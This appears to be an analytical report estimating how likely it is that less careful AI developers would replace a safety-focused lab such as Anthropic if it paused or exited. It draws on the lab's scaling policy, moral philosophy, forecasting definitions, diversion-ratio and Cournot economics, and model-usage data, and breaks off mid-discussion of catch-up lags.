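# Estimating the probability that less careful developers would replace a safety-focused AI lab

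## The claim and the event to be forecast

Some companies build artificial intelligence that their own leaders call potentially catastrophic. When critics ask why they do not stop, these companies often answer with the replacement claim, which is that less careful developers would fill the gap if a safety-focused lab were absent. A safety-focused lab is a developer that presents reducing catastrophic risk as a main reason it exists. A forecaster also has to judge whether a given company deserves the label.

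The claim that less careful developers would replace a safety-focused lab is a forecast, though people who make it tend to state it as a fact about competition. Nobody has seen a world in which the lab is missing and everyone else carries on. Before anyone can estimate the claim's probability, they need to know exactly what would have to happen for it to come true.

### The claim in its makers' words

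Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the claim in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. This version took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all frontier developers, meaning those building the most capable models at a given time. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful developers could no longer carry out their safety work. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

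Anthropic was making a prediction and had no example of a developer pausing alone to cite. It gave no number for "likely enough", and it kept the same sentence in the July 2026 version of the policy.

When version 3.0 came out, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Futurism also printed the remarks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

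Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the case in two other forms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he recalled the company's founding idea that by building carefully and setting an example, it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be "if we didn't exist".

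These similar-sounding statements are about different events. Kaplan's statement and the policy concern a pause, while Amodei's November essay concerns a world where the company never existed. They also point to different successors. A successor is any developer that takes over part of the absent lab's customers, staff, computing power or research position. An established American rival could take over Anthropic's customers quickly, while a state-backed project in an authoritarian country might never get most of them but might be far more dangerous with the few it did get.

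The claim matters in practice because Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause around it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the commitment always had an exception. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second extended the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The replacement reasoning stayed in a footnote for years, until version 3.0 moved it to the introduction. That version also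 changed the default from strong protections, which Anthropic might lower if rivals did not match them, to weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to version 3.0 lists the cases in which Anthropic still promises to delay. The first is when it has a clear lead, meaning that it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves. Anthropic then promises to delay as needed to match them. If a competitor merely adopts a better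 protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a serious effort to match it but not necessarily a delay. It has made no promise to delay in other cases. In April it clarified in its version history that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the July text adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

Critics have judged this harshly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Williams and Freund came to a milder view. They think the collective action problem is real, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they also observe that a company using the old exit clause would have had an incentive to argue that it added little risk, even when it added a lot. That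 incentive remains under version 3.0, which allows for "marginal risk analysis", Anthropic's name for the argument that its own systems' risks matter relatively less because other systems pose risks anyway. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on such an analysis, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it, and Anthropic must describe how its capabilities and protections compare with those of competitors. These requirements help somewhat, but Anthropic still assesses a claim it benefits from, so outsiders have good reason to make their own estimate.

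On 30 November 2026, Anthropic unilaterally delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, for its next frontier system by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, that current models stay available, and that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees away from frontier work, partly to alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. This is a small version of the unilateral pause that the policy describes, but six weeks is probably too short to reveal much about whether less careful developers would replace a lab that pauses.

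In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is in tension with the claim that less careful developers would replace Anthropic, because Anthropic's change of mind would not make its rivals more careful.

### An older argument

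The reasoning is much older than the AI industry. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Jonathan Glover (1975) examined arguments that a single person's act is too insignificant to matter, including "if I don't do it, someone else will." He remarks that most people are disinclined to take this argument very seriously in particular cases, but that it is very hard to challenge for anyone who thinks moral decisions should rest mainly or wholly on their consequences. The difficulty, as Shelly Kagan (2011) puts it in *Do I Make a Difference?*, is that a consequentialist can condemn an act only when it makes a difference.

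Glover distinguished this argument from a related one, that one person's contribution is too small to notice. In his best-known case, covered in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people at lunch, and each bandit takes one baked bean from every bowl. The villagers go hungry, although no single bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover responds with a principle of divisibility, under which each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the total harm, even if that fraction is imperceptible.

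Divisibility does not refute the replacement claim, because an AI company can think its contribution is enormous and still hold that others would make the same one. Whether they would is a question of fact, and usually an uncertain one. If there is a 20% chance that nobody would replace the company, its withdrawal makes a difference in expectation, which a consequentialist again has to weigh.

Glover also noted that a refusal can change other people, because "acts of moral independence" help to create a climate with less social pressure. A lab's exit might likewise change how its successors behave, so a forecaster cannot simply assume that rivals would take over its customers and otherwise act as they do today.

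Sam Altman used this argument in the founding of OpenAI. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later released in litigation between them, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman's reasoning and Anthropic's policy both rest on the claims that someone will develop AI and that it matters who does. But OpenAI joined Google in the race instead of replacing it. People who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic, and OpenAI is now one of Anthropic's leading competitors. A lab that enters the field to keep out someone worse may just add another developer.

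### Probabilities for a world that does not exist

A 60% chance that the replacement claim is true is a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. It can't be measured as a frequency, because nobody can rerun history a hundred times without Anthropic and count the outcomes. It can be defined through betting instead. Someone who assigns an event a probability of 0.6 regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Two people with different information can assign different probabilities without either of them having reasoned badly.

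Some probability estimates are still better than others. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely come true. Assessing calibration takes many forecasts, so the outcome of a single forecast about one lab is very little evidence of it.

The claim is also often a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened under conditions that did not occur. No observation can settle a claim such as "If nobody had founded Anthropic, OpenAI would have its customers today." "If Anthropic closes next year, OpenAI will have most of its customers by 2029" is a conditional forecast, but it too becomes a counterfactual if Anthropic does not close next year. In both cases a forecaster has to rely on indirect evidence, mainly from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to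 the present one for their frequencies to inform the forecast. Companies that withdrew from a market are the obvious candidates.

### Four kinds of absence

Absence here means whichever of these a forecast specifies: the lab was never founded, it stopped frontier development, it closed, or it withdrew from one product or contract. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which changes the probability.

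If nobody had founded Anthropic, its researchers would have worked elsewhere for more than five years, its investors would have used their money differently, and rivals would have had that time to take its place. This suggests that rivals would have replaced it almost completely. But Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so without Anthropic, part of what it does might not have happened yet at any company.

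If Anthropic had never existed, the developers in its place would also be different. In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic credits the first version with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. If Anthropic is right about its influence, rivals that never had its example would be less careful than today's rivals, and a comparison with today's OpenAI would overstate how careful they would be. This is the scenario that bears on whether founding the lab was a good idea, and it has the least evidence.

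A lab that stops frontier development still has products to sell, staff, computing power and a public voice. It can use them for safety research, as Anthropic has begun to do on a small scale with the employees it is moving. Customers would leave gradually as the lab's models fell behind, at a rate that would depend largely on how fast rivals improved. It also matters a great deal whether the stop is permanent, because customers who expect a better model soon have little reason to switch.

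If the lab closed, all its customers would need another supplier immediately. Rivals already have products on sale, so most paid use would probably move to them within months, as far as their computing capacity allowed. The lab's safety research and its influence on policy would not necessarily pass to anyone. Rivals might therefore replace nearly all of the lab's sales but leave much of its research unreplaced.

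Withdrawal from one product or contract is the easiest case to think about, because the buyer is still there and a forecaster can often list the few suppliers that might step in. The chance that one of them does can be close to one or close to zero, depending on the terms. Suppose the lab withdrew because it refused a condition, such as a use of its model that it considered unsafe. Any supplier that then takes the contract on the original terms has accepted that condition, so it is almost by definition less careful on that point, whatever its record elsewhere. This makes single contracts a poor guide to the other three kinds of absence, although they produce the most vivid stories of replacement.

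### From slogan to question

"Someone worse would do it" leaves nearly everything open. To turn it into something that can come out true or false, a forecaster has to fix the kind of absence, a time limit, the activity to measure, the share that counts as "filled" and the margin that counts as "worse". Here is one way to do it:

> Suppose that on 1 January 2027 Anthropic permanently stops training models more capable than those it already has, but keeps selling its existing models. It does this by choice, not because of a law, a court order or an agreement among developers. On 31 December 2028, will other developers have taken up at least 80% of the paid use of AI models that Anthropic would otherwise have served, and will their average catastrophic risk per unit of use, weighted by how much each has taken up, be at least 1.25 times what Anthropic's would have been?

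The question includes the phrase "by its own decision" to exclude causes that would also affect other developers, because the claim is about the effects of Anthropic's exit itself. If Anthropic stopped because Congress had passed a law or a model had caused a disaster, the same law or disaster would probably slow its rivals too, and replacement would look less likely than it is after a voluntary exit.

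Two years is a compromise. The policy concerns the risk of falling behind, which takes longer than a few weeks. Over ten years, so much else would change that nobody could tell what effect the exit had. The deadline also determines the importance of the catch-up lag, which is the time a rival needs to reach a capability that the leading developer already has. A six-month lag could decide the outcome over three months but hardly matters over two years.

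This report takes paid use as the activity because companies count it. Paid use also connects to the diversion ratio, which economists who study mergers already estimate. This is the fraction of customers leaving one product who move to a given other product. Somebody who cares about who trains the first dangerous model should instead measure computing power spent on frontier training, which could easily give a different answer.

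The fraction of the absent lab's activity that others take up within the stated time is the replacement share, written r. It is easy to measure wrongly. The right comparison is between rivals at the deadline without the lab and rivals at the deadline with it:

r = (rivals' activity without the lab − rivals' activity with the lab) ÷ (activity the lab would have had)

Suppose rivals serve 50 units of use on the day the lab exits and 94 two years later. If the lab had stayed, it would have served 30 units by then and rivals would have served 70. The exit therefore gave rivals 24 of the lab's 30 units, so r is 24/30, or 0.8. Counting all 44 units of the rivals' growth would wrongly suggest that they had more than replaced the lab. If the exit also led rivals to slow down, r could be negative.

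The margin for "worse" applies to the risk ratio k, the successors' risk per unit of activity divided by the absent lab's. The successors are worse if k is above 1. The example sets the threshold at 1.25 because nobody can measure catastrophic risk precisely enough to distinguish 1.02 from 1, and because a 2% difference would hardly justify building something dangerous. Both 80% and 1.25 are judgement calls, and a careful forecaster would give probabilities for several values of each.

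Even if Anthropic does stop, nobody can observe the customers it would have had in 2028 or the care it would have taken. The people who set the question have to agree in advance on stand-ins for these, perhaps a sales forecast from before the exit and a panel of outside evaluators who rate each developer's practices against a fixed list. If Anthropic does not stop, the question is void and forecasters receive no score.

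### Two factors and a share

The question has two parts, and its probability is a product:

P(replaced by worse) = P(filled) × P(successors worse, given filled)

In the example, "filled" means that r is at least 0.8, and "worse" means that k is at least 1.25. The formula is just the definition of conditional probability, but using it requires an argument for both steps. Showing that customers would find another supplier supports only P(filled).

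The conditions in Anthropic's appendix on competitors closely match the two parts of the replacement claim. The company promises to delay when it has a clear lead, which is when nobody could soon fill the gap at the frontier and P(filled) is low. It also promises to delay when all its competitors have strong safety measures, which is when P(successors worse, given filled) is low. In effect, Anthropic has agreed to delay when there is clear or strong evidence that the replacement claim is false. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be, the policy is to treat the claim as true.

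The words "given filled" matter because the same conditions can affect both factors. For example, there might be two equally likely futures. In one, rivals race, with a 0.9 chance of filling the gap and a 0.8 chance of being worse than the lab if they do. In the other, regulators restrain everyone, and the chances are 0.5 and 0.2. The probability that worse developers fill the gap is the average of 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) and 0.10 (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.41. Multiplying the average chance of filling the gap (0.7) by the average chance of being worse (0.5) gives only 0.35, because it ignores that rivals are more likely to be racing if the gap is filled. The claim has a 0.59 chance of failing, either because nobody fills the gap (0.30) or because the developers who fill it are no worse than the lab (0.29).

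P(filled) is also easy to confuse with the expected replacement share, which is the average of r over all possible outcomes. One forecaster might be certain that rivals would take up exactly 75% of the lab's activity, while another sees a 75% chance that they would take up all of it and a 25% chance that they would take up none. Both expect a share of 0.75, but with a threshold of 80%, the first forecaster's P(filled) is 0 and the second's is 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 70% raises the first forecaster's P(filled) to 1, even though that forecaster still expects the same outcome.

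A forecaster needs both the probability of replacement and the expected share replaced. The replacement claim is a yes-or-no statement, so only a probability can answer it or be scored against past cases in which others did or did not fill a gap. A probability is also more useful when harm arrives all at once, because an average share of customers is nearly useless if the danger depends on whether anyone trains a particular model at all. Where risk grows roughly in proportion to activity, the expected share is the better guide, and together with k it determines whether an exit raises or lowers total risk (the worked estimate derives the break-even point). The expected share also accounts for partial replacement. If rivals take up three quarters of what a lab did, "someone else would do it" is false of the remaining quarter.

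## Where the lab's customers would go

A forecaster can use diversion ratios to estimate where a missing lab's customers would go. Merger regulators use these ratios to measure the share of one merging firm's customers who see the other as their next choice. The ratios predict where customers would want to go, but predicting whether rivals would have the capacity to serve them requires a separate model of supply.

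### Diversion ratios

If 100 companies drop Claude and 40 of them move to OpenAI, the diversion ratio from Claude to OpenAI is 0.4. Some of the 100 may stop using AI models and go back to writing their own code. Economists call this the outside option, meaning anything a customer does other than buy one of the products under study. If rivals keep their prices and products the same, the diversion ratios to all other developers add up to the replacement share r, and the remaining customers choose the outside option.

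The proportional rule gives a rough estimate of the diversion from product j to product k from market shares alone:

diversion from j to k = share of k ÷ (1 − share of j)

Proportional diversion assumes that people who leave product j have the same tastes as everyone else, so they spread across the remaining products in proportion to their popularity. This rule follows from the logit model, the simplest standard model of how people choose among products. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, mention a perception that antitrust agencies use the rule when they lack better data.

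A textbook example shows how the proportional rule goes wrong. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive, a quarter take red buses and a quarter take blue buses. If the red buses stop running, the rule implies that two thirds of their passengers would drive (0.50 ÷ 0.75), though nearly all of them would presumably take a blue bus.

The answer also depends on why customers leave. A small price rise drives away only the customers who were already close to leaving, while a closure forces everyone out, including the most loyal. Conlon and Mortimer show that a given customer's next choice is the same in both cases, but the mix of customers who leave is different. In a well-known set of car data, estimates based on removing one car put the switch to the outside option (buying none of the cars) around 30% lower than estimates based on small price changes. For a lab that closes, the removal estimate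 is the right one. British merger regulators already ask shoppers where they would go if a store closed.

### Customers who want the same kind of model

AI models come in at least two kinds, and customers might switch more readily between models of the same kind. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own or its partners' servers and sells access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. If a company that pays for a closed model cares about support, reliability or top performance, it will probably look first at other closed models for a replacement.

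The nested logit model allows for this by sorting products into groups, or nests. Its nesting parameter, σ, lies between 0 and 1. At σ = 0 the groups make no difference and the proportional rule holds. As σ approaches 1, customers who lose a product almost always choose another from the same group.

Suppose closed models A, B and C have 30%, 30% and 20% of the market, open-weight models have the other 20%, and there is no outside option. If A disappears, open-weight models receive 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 29%, of A's customers under the proportional rule.

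With nested logit, the calculation starts inside the closed group. A accounted for 30 of the group's 80 points, so B and C make up the remaining 62.5%. The group as a whole becomes less attractive, but by much less than 37.5%, because many of A's customers are nearly as happy with B or C. The model captures this by raising the remaining fraction to the power 1 − σ. With σ = 0.78:

0.625^0.22 ≈ 0.902

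The closed group's weight therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.902, or about 0.721, while the open group's weight stays at 0.20. The open group's new market share is 0.20 ÷ (0.721 + 0.20), or 21.7%. It has gained 1.7 points out of A's 30, which is about 6% of A's customers. B and C divide the other 94% in proportion to their sizes. (If A had merely raised its price slightly, about 7% of the customers who left would have gone to open-weight models.)

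An outside option changes both results. Suppose the same four groups of products serve only half of the potential demand. A then has 15% of the larger market, and the outside option, in a group of its own, has 50%. The table gives the percentage of A's customers who go to each destination.

| Destination | Proportional, no outside option | Nested, no outside option | Proportional, half outside | Nested, half outside |
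|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 42.9 | 56.6 | 17.6 | 50.2 |
| C | 28.6 | 37.7 | 11.8 | 33.5 |
| Open-weight models | 28.6 | 5.7 | 11.8 | 2.7 |
| Outside option | none | none | 58.8 | 13.6 |

Without an outside option, r must be 1, because every customer has to go to another developer. With half of demand outside, r is about 0.41 under the proportional rule and 0.86 under nested logit. The forecasting question about Anthropic set the threshold for "filled" at 80%, so the choice of model alone could decide the answer. The nested figure seems closer to the truth for businesses that have built products on AI, since few of them would stop using it. The proportional rule treats them as no more likely to choose AI than anyone else in the potential market.

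### What usage data show

The value of 0.78 comes from *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026). OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through a single connection, which makes switching unusually easy. Lisk collected usage and price data for 53 models from 11 providers over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. Usage is measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Open-weight models accounted for about a quarter of the tokens, close to the 20% in the example.

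The posted prices of individual models hardly changed during those weeks, so Lisk could not use them to estimate how customers responded to price. Lisk instead combined each provider's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers, which gave 20 products whose average prices did change. To separate the effect of price from changes in popularity, Lisk used counts of competing products and quality ratings of related products as instrumental variables. When one product's price rose by 1%, demand for another product in the same group rose by 0.126% on average, compared with 0.008% for a product in the other group. The ratio is about 15, with a 95% interval from 10 to 49.

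The ratio compares percentage changes for individual products and depends on each group's size relative to the whole market, including the outside option, so it does not mean that open-weight models would get a fifteenth of a closed lab's customers. With the same σ, the ratio in the example without an outside option is only about 5. The estimate of σ is more useful. At the ends of its 95% interval, 0.69 and 0.87, about 8% and 3% of A's customers would go to open-weight models.

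The real uncertainty is wider than that. Lisk assumed that the outside option had half the market, because OpenRouter's data don't cover people who buy elsewhere. The results barely change if the outside share is a third, but at 60% the ratio jumps to 52, and at two thirds σ goes above 1, where the model no longer makes sense. The combined prices are also imperfect, because a product's average price falls when its users move to a cheaper model in the same tier, even if no model's price has changed. Lisk's outside option also includes buying the same models directly from their developers, so a forecaster cannot use it to estimate how many people would stop using AI.

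*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks how use of existing models changed when new ones came out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell almost one for one as use of the new model grew. Use of other leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet later displaced Claude 3.7 in the same way, although many users stayed with the older model.

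These customers were choosing between two Claude models, and if Anthropic closed they would have neither, so the finding doesn't show that they would be reluctant to go elsewhere. It does have an implication for the choice of groups. Lisk put all closed models in one group, which assumes that Claude users see OpenAI and Google as close substitutes. If they instead see Claude as its own category, Anthropic's exit would empty a whole group, and nested logit would distribute its customers across the remaining groups in proportion to their size. In the example, that brings the share going to open-weight models back up to 29%.

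The evidence does not show which grouping is better. Lisk tested only the division between open and closed models. Demirer and colleagues compared usage before and after each release, without a control group, on a platform that was growing fast enough to hide a modest loss by a rival. Any estimate from 6% to 29% is defensible for the share of a closed lab's customers who would move to open-weight models. The choice of estimate affects the risk ratio k more than r, because it changes which successors get the customers.

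Other releases seem to have brought in new use. Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 both grew quickly while use of the other leading models changed little. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of the same marketplace, Fradkin (2025) also concluded that some releases expand the market while others mainly take users from existing models. If a model created new use, some of that use might disappear with the model. For example, Grok Code Fast 1 was free in at least one popular coding app, and people who used it because it was free would not necessarily pay for something else. An exit by a cheap provider could therefore eliminate more use than an exit by an expensive one, whose customers have already shown that they will pay.

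How quickly customers would move is a separate question. Demirer and colleagues also had data on companies that use models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. More than half of these companies used a single model in a given month, and most of the rest still put over 90% of their use into one. The researchers interpret this as companies trying other models while relying on one. However, OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure during the study, which ended in June 2025, so these companies had less reason to spread their use than companies that could also choose Claude or Gemini.

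Individual users seem less attached to one provider than companies are. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 users of AI chat services in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which services they used, 82% used at least two, and the average was 2.8. They recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, so their respondents were probably more willing than most users to try new services. Even so, someone who already has a second account can switch in a minute, while a company with one model built into its software has to rewrite and retest its prompts.

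Over two years that difference probably matters little, because customers already switch models quickly by choice and could surely do so if they had to. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter use peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's share passed 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both in late August. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed in February.

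If Anthropic stopped training new models but kept selling old ones, as in the forecasting question, the customers who care most about capability would leave first. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used the most capable models on average and translators the least capable. So programmers would probably be among the first to leave, and they would look for another model near the frontier. Customers with simpler needs might stay for years or switch to a cheaper model.

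### The pull of cheap open-weight models

In November 2026 the chairs of the US House's Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China reported that many American companies were adopting Chinese models. If the division between open and closed models is as strong as Lisk's estimate implies, few should be leaving closed models for open Chinese ones. According to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays CNBC's coverage, the chairs' report attributes the spread of Chinese models to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the leading models. Airbnb and DoorDash dealt with the investigators. Cursor, a popular coding tool, had built its own Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

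The committees gave reasons and examples but no diversion ratio. Their examples do show one way OpenRouter data could understate the shift to open-weight models. A Cursor customer who switches from Claude to Composer 2 has moved to a model built on a Chinese one, and may not know it. The customer still pays Cursor, which can run the model without going through a marketplace such as OpenRouter.

Price gives companies a strong reason to switch to open-weight models, which Demirer and colleagues estimated cost 87% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter use rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, but fell back to 25% by December. Swings this large within a year suggest that customers often move between open and closed models, although some of the change reflects new use, such as the rush to Grok Code Fast 1, rather than switching.

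Political pressure could also close off this route. The committees proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, and Cursor told them it would explore phasing such models out. Under30CEO's *Chinese AI Models Face a Rethink as Cursor Weighs an Exit* (2026) reports the committees' view that no American open-weight model offers the same mix of price and quality. If Congress adopted the ban before a closed American lab left the market, more of the lab's customers would go to its closed American rivals. A forecaster who thinks a ban is likely should choose a number closer to 6% than to 29%.

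### Removing a product to see what happens

The most direct way to measure diversion is to take a product away and record what people buy instead. Conlon and Mortimer removed six top-selling snacks from vending machines, singly or in pairs, and found significant diversion to the remaining products, with clear differences between manufacturers. They also found substantial switching in their earlier experiments, reported in *Effects of Product Availability*. Because the researchers chose when to remove each product, changes in customers' tastes could not have caused the removals. But switching is far easier for someone who wants a snack now and has perhaps thirty others to choose from than for a bank that has spent a year fitting a model into its software.

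Nobody has published a comparable experiment with AI models. Demirer and colleagues say the ideal experiment would randomly give some users access to a model and not others. A marketplace or a large employer could do this by hiding one model from a random tenth of its users for a month. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis, 2022) lists cheaper sources of similar information, including customer surveys and tests that show different customers different search results.

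The closest events so far to a lab's removal are disputes in which a developer cuts off a customer. In June 2025 Anthropic blocked the coding company Windsurf from using Claude after news emerged that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. A larger case nearly followed in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August. On 28 August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. It explained that Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service.

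OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended Cursor's access on the day of the deadline, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds its newest ones.

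Even a completed cut-off would have been a weak test. OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to a post by Cursor co-founder Michael Truell quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Users who wanted to keep those models could also connect their own OpenAI account for some features or install OpenAI's coding extension inside Cursor, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). In Cursor's data alone, some of these users would have looked like customers OpenAI had lost, when they had only changed how they paid for its models. Other users might have left Cursor at the same time because of its new owner.

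Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company planned to provide more computing power for Claude on Cursor, as Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports. A rival was thus offering to replace OpenAI's models eleven weeks before they were due to be withdrawn. The new agreement includes stronger protections on how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used. The replacement claim assumes that a developer that refuses a customer will lose the business to someone else, but in this case OpenAI threatened to leave while rivals were ready to step in, and it kept the customer on better terms.

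### Whether rivals would supply the extra use

Diversion ratios don't account for how suppliers respond. If a large lab closed, demand for its rivals' models would jump, and the rivals could expand, raise their prices, or both. The simplest model of this is Cournot competition, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price adjusts until buyers purchase the total.

Suppose N identical firms sell the same product at a constant cost of c per unit, and the price falls in a straight line as total output Q rises, so that P = a − bQ. Each firm chooses the output q that maximises its profit, (P − c)q, taking the other firms' output as given. Its best choice is q = (P − c) ÷ b. Putting N such firms into the price equation gives

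output per firm = (a − c) ÷ (b(N + 1))

If one firm leaves, N − 1 remain, and each of them now produces (a − c) ÷ (bN). The rivals' combined increase is

(N − 1) × [(a − c) ÷ (bN) − (a − c) ÷ (b(N + 1))] = (N − 1)(a − c) ÷ (bN(N + 1))

Dividing this by the output of the firm that left gives

r = (N − 1) ÷ N = 1 − 1/N

With four firms, r is 75%. If (a − c) ÷ b is 100, each of the four produces 20 units, or 80 in total. After one leaves, the other three produce 25 each, or 75 in total. They replace 15 of the 20 lost units, and buyers don't buy the other 5 because the price is higher. With two firms r would be 50%, with five it would be 80%, which is the threshold in the forecasting question, and with ten it would be 90%.

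The result holds even if the firms have different costs. Each rival still responds to a given price rise by adding the same amount of output, and buyers cut their total purchases by that amount too, so the N − 1 rivals together replace (N − 1)/N of the missing output. In this model, a lab with half the market and a lab with a twentieth of it have the same replacement share, as long as every rival can expand.

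That last condition is doubtful for AI. Serving a model takes specialised chips, and a company whose chips are all in use cannot expand at constant cost. Demirer and colleagues found signs of this on OpenRouter, where busier providers tended to be slower. If chips limit supply, rivals would be selling all they could produce whether or not the lab existed, so r could be close to zero at first unless they also got the lab's chips.

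The number of firms can also change. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Most of the newcomers ran open-weight models that others had trained, while the number of closed-model developers stayed at 10 from April 2025 on. New firms would push r above the Cournot figure, but mostly with open-weight models. This is another reason to think 6% is too low for the open-weight share.

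Unlike Cournot firms, AI companies also don't seem to maximise short-run profit. Lisk estimated that a 1% price rise reduces a typical product's sales by only 0.78%, though the estimate depends heavily on the assumed outside option. A firm in that position could raise its price, sell less and earn more. Lisk suggests that AI companies may keep prices low to attract users and make their products hard to leave. Such companies would see a rival's exit as a chance to win customers and would be slower to raise prices, so buyers would have less reason to cut back.

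By contrast, assuming a single, uniform product makes the estimate of r too high, because customers who find the remaining models worse will use them less, and rivals will replace less of the lost output. Over a few months, the chip shortage probably matters most and keeps r below 75%. Over two years, new entrants and competition for customers probably matter more, and r could well exceed 80%, provided the lab's computing power goes to other developers.

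### Customers and frontier research

Most customers don't use the most capable models, so a high replacement share for customers doesn't mean that anyone has taken over the lab's work at the frontier. On the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues used, the best model available in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but half of all OpenRouter tokens came from models at or below about 0.44, and 90% from models at or below about 0.6. A rival could win many of these customers with a fast, cheap model well behind the frontier, as xAI did with Grok Code Fast 1.

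The companies that gain the lab's customers may not train models at all. Dozens of firms on OpenRouter only run models that others have published, and Cursor built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. A government laboratory with no paying customers could also train the most dangerous model in the world, and figures on paid use would not include it.

Customers' payments help fund a lab's next round of training, but those payments can shrink when customers switch providers. Suppose a company spends $100 on a closed model, then moves the same number of tokens to an open-weight model at the 87% discount that Demirer and colleagues estimated. The new provider replaces all of the lost use, measured in tokens, but receives only $13. If it merely runs a model that someone else trained, perhaps none of that money pays for research.

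## How fast rivals would match its capabilities

Customers can switch to another supplier within weeks, but only to a model that already exists. If the absent lab had the most capable model, customers have no equal to switch to until a rival builds one. The time this takes is the catch-up lag, and it matters even if a rival would eventually have built the same model. For example, if a rival needs two years to match a model that is good at breaking into computers, software companies have two years to fix their products, but if it needs two weeks, they have almost no time.

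### From a lag to a probability

To estimate the probability of replacement, a forecaster needs P(L ≤ T), the chance that the lag L is no longer than T months. The average lag is not enough by itself, because lags vary.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. As a rough model of this spread, a forecaster could set the median lag at seven months and assume that the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. About 90% of lags then fall between 3.6 and 13.5 months, and

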